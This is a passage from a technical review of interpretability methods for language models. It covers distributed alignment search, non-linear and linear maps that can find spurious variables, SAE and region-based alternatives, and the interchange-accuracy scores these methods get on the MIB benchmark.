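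The team also used a language task in which one person gives something to another, as in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. They also aligned it with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task, so the problem also occurs in networks the theorem doesn't cover.

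Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. But if they allow any map, they learn nothing from a success, and no principle specifies how complex a map may be. The same problem arose in an older philosophical debate about when a physical system implements a computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper, early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's, and critics showed that this was trivially easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues propose judging mappings by how well they generalise and predict.

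The experiments offer some support for that proposal. When the names in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences, the non-linear map failed, so it had not found a general variable for name order. Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest Pythia model through training, where it started to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training, whereas a linear map's accuracy rose at roughly the same time as the model's. That is a reason to trust linear maps more, although they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the map to linear functions when there is independent reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy trades off against complexity.

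### Scores on a common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later tested distributed alignments on several models and tasks. It compared DAS with methods that train a mask to select which ready-made units to replace, where the units are the layer's neurons, its principal components, or the latents of public SAEs. A final baseline replaced the whole activation.

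The table gives interchange accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The first three variables are facts about a city, which the method has to change one at a time. The next three come from multiple-choice questions, either simple ones about an object's colour or school science ones. "Position" is the correct choice's place in the list, and "letter" is the answer the model gives. The carry is the 1 carried to the tens column in two-digit addition.

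| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Position, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter, colour questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
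| Position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. This supports the view that subspaces are better units than neurons, although DAS has the advantage of building directions for the variable being tested, while the other methods only choose among existing units. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the best-layer score for the carry was 35 for DAS and 43 for neurons, though Mueller and colleagues regard the Gemma results on this task as chance.

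SAE latents scored below neurons on average in all seven rows. This agrees with the synthetic tests, in which SAEs often missed the true directions, but it applies only to the SAEs in the benchmark. The neurons' scores don't imply a localist code, because a mask may keep any number of neurons, and a variable spread over hundreds of them can still score well.

The letter in the colour questions is easy to find at the best layer, since even replacing the whole activation gives a score of 100. The position is a better test because the method has to change which choice the model selects without carrying over the source's letters.

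### Non-linear training and local regions

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team entered this part of the competition, with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through a squashing function (tanh), and the other adds a small neural network.

On Llama, the simpler version raised the average for a city's continent from 75 to 84, for its country from 58 to 70, and for its language from 63 to 72. The more flexible version scored almost the same (83, 70 and 72). It also raised the score for the position variable in the colour questions from 77 to 81. The simpler version did not help with the carry, averaging 53 against 54 for ordinary DAS.

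Arad and colleagues caution that such a method might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. The flexible version should be less prone to this than a non-linear map that is also used during the test, because it uses its extra network only during training. The simpler version scores similarly, which suggests that the extra flexibility isn't the main source of the gains.

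Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, first released in February 2026, allow non-linear structure without fitting it to the variable. Their method divides the space of activations into regions, each with a centre and ten directions of its own. It describes an activation as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and z is the position within the region. Learning the regions requires no labels. A trained mask then selects centres and directions for each variable, as in the SAE tests. The table shows best-layer scores:

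| Variable | Gemma: regions | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: DAS | Llama: regions | Llama: SAE | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 56.8 | 69.1 |
| Country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 64.1 |
| Position | 80.2 | 64.9 | 92.0 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 91.7 |

The regions beat SAE latents throughout and nearly match DAS on facts about cities, but they fall far behind DAS on position. On Llama's position variable, they also score below PCA (74.3) and neurons (75.0). Shafran and colleagues scored their method on the benchmark's validation data and took the other figures from the published tables, so the small leads over DAS on continents may not be meaningful.

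They also repeated the Gemma tests using only the centres. The scores for cities barely changed (86, 64 and 59), while the score for position fell from 80 to 39. For a city's continent, it is apparently enough to know which regions the activation is in. This resembles a localist code, with one indicator per region, except that the mask may select many regions. The position of an answer depends on where the activation lies within its region, which such indicators cannot represent.

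### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Keeping the map linear doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that an invertible linear map can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. The map does this by combining a direction that separates the inputs by some property with another that changes the output, even though the first doesn't influence the second when the network runs normally.

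One example is an algorithm that nobody would expect a language model to use, in which the gender of a singular subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose coordinate d is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. Coordinate s controls the verb, with positive values giving a plural, and is −0.5 for both subjects because both are singular. The intervention takes "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, and replaces the base's component along the diagonal between the two axes with the source's. The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the projection of that difference on the diagonal is (1, 1). The base therefore moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural.

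In this example, no rotation can move s by more than 1, so the trick would fail if s started at −2. A linear map that also stretches or skews the axes has no such limit. For instance, with coordinates d and s − 3d, replacing d raises s by 6. The theorem requires the two groups of inputs to be tight and well separated compared with the distance to be covered along the output direction. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

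A test of this on real models used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the whole activation and then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, interventions with this map showed a strong effect of the subject's gender on the verb's number, although plain rotations did much worse.

The same kind of map also succeeded, as measured by interchange accuracy, on the benchmark's hard case, the carry in Llama. But when the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace, the model still answered 98.8% of additions correctly, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The model hardly needs the subspace for addition, although other parts might have compensated for the loss. In another test, the researchers used the carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than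 10, which no carrying algorithm would do.

They also mapped the two coordinates by moving activations to every part of the plane and recording the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the areas that produced the matching verb forms. For the gender and carry variables, all the original inputs lay in an area where the output stayed the same, because the inputs differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other.
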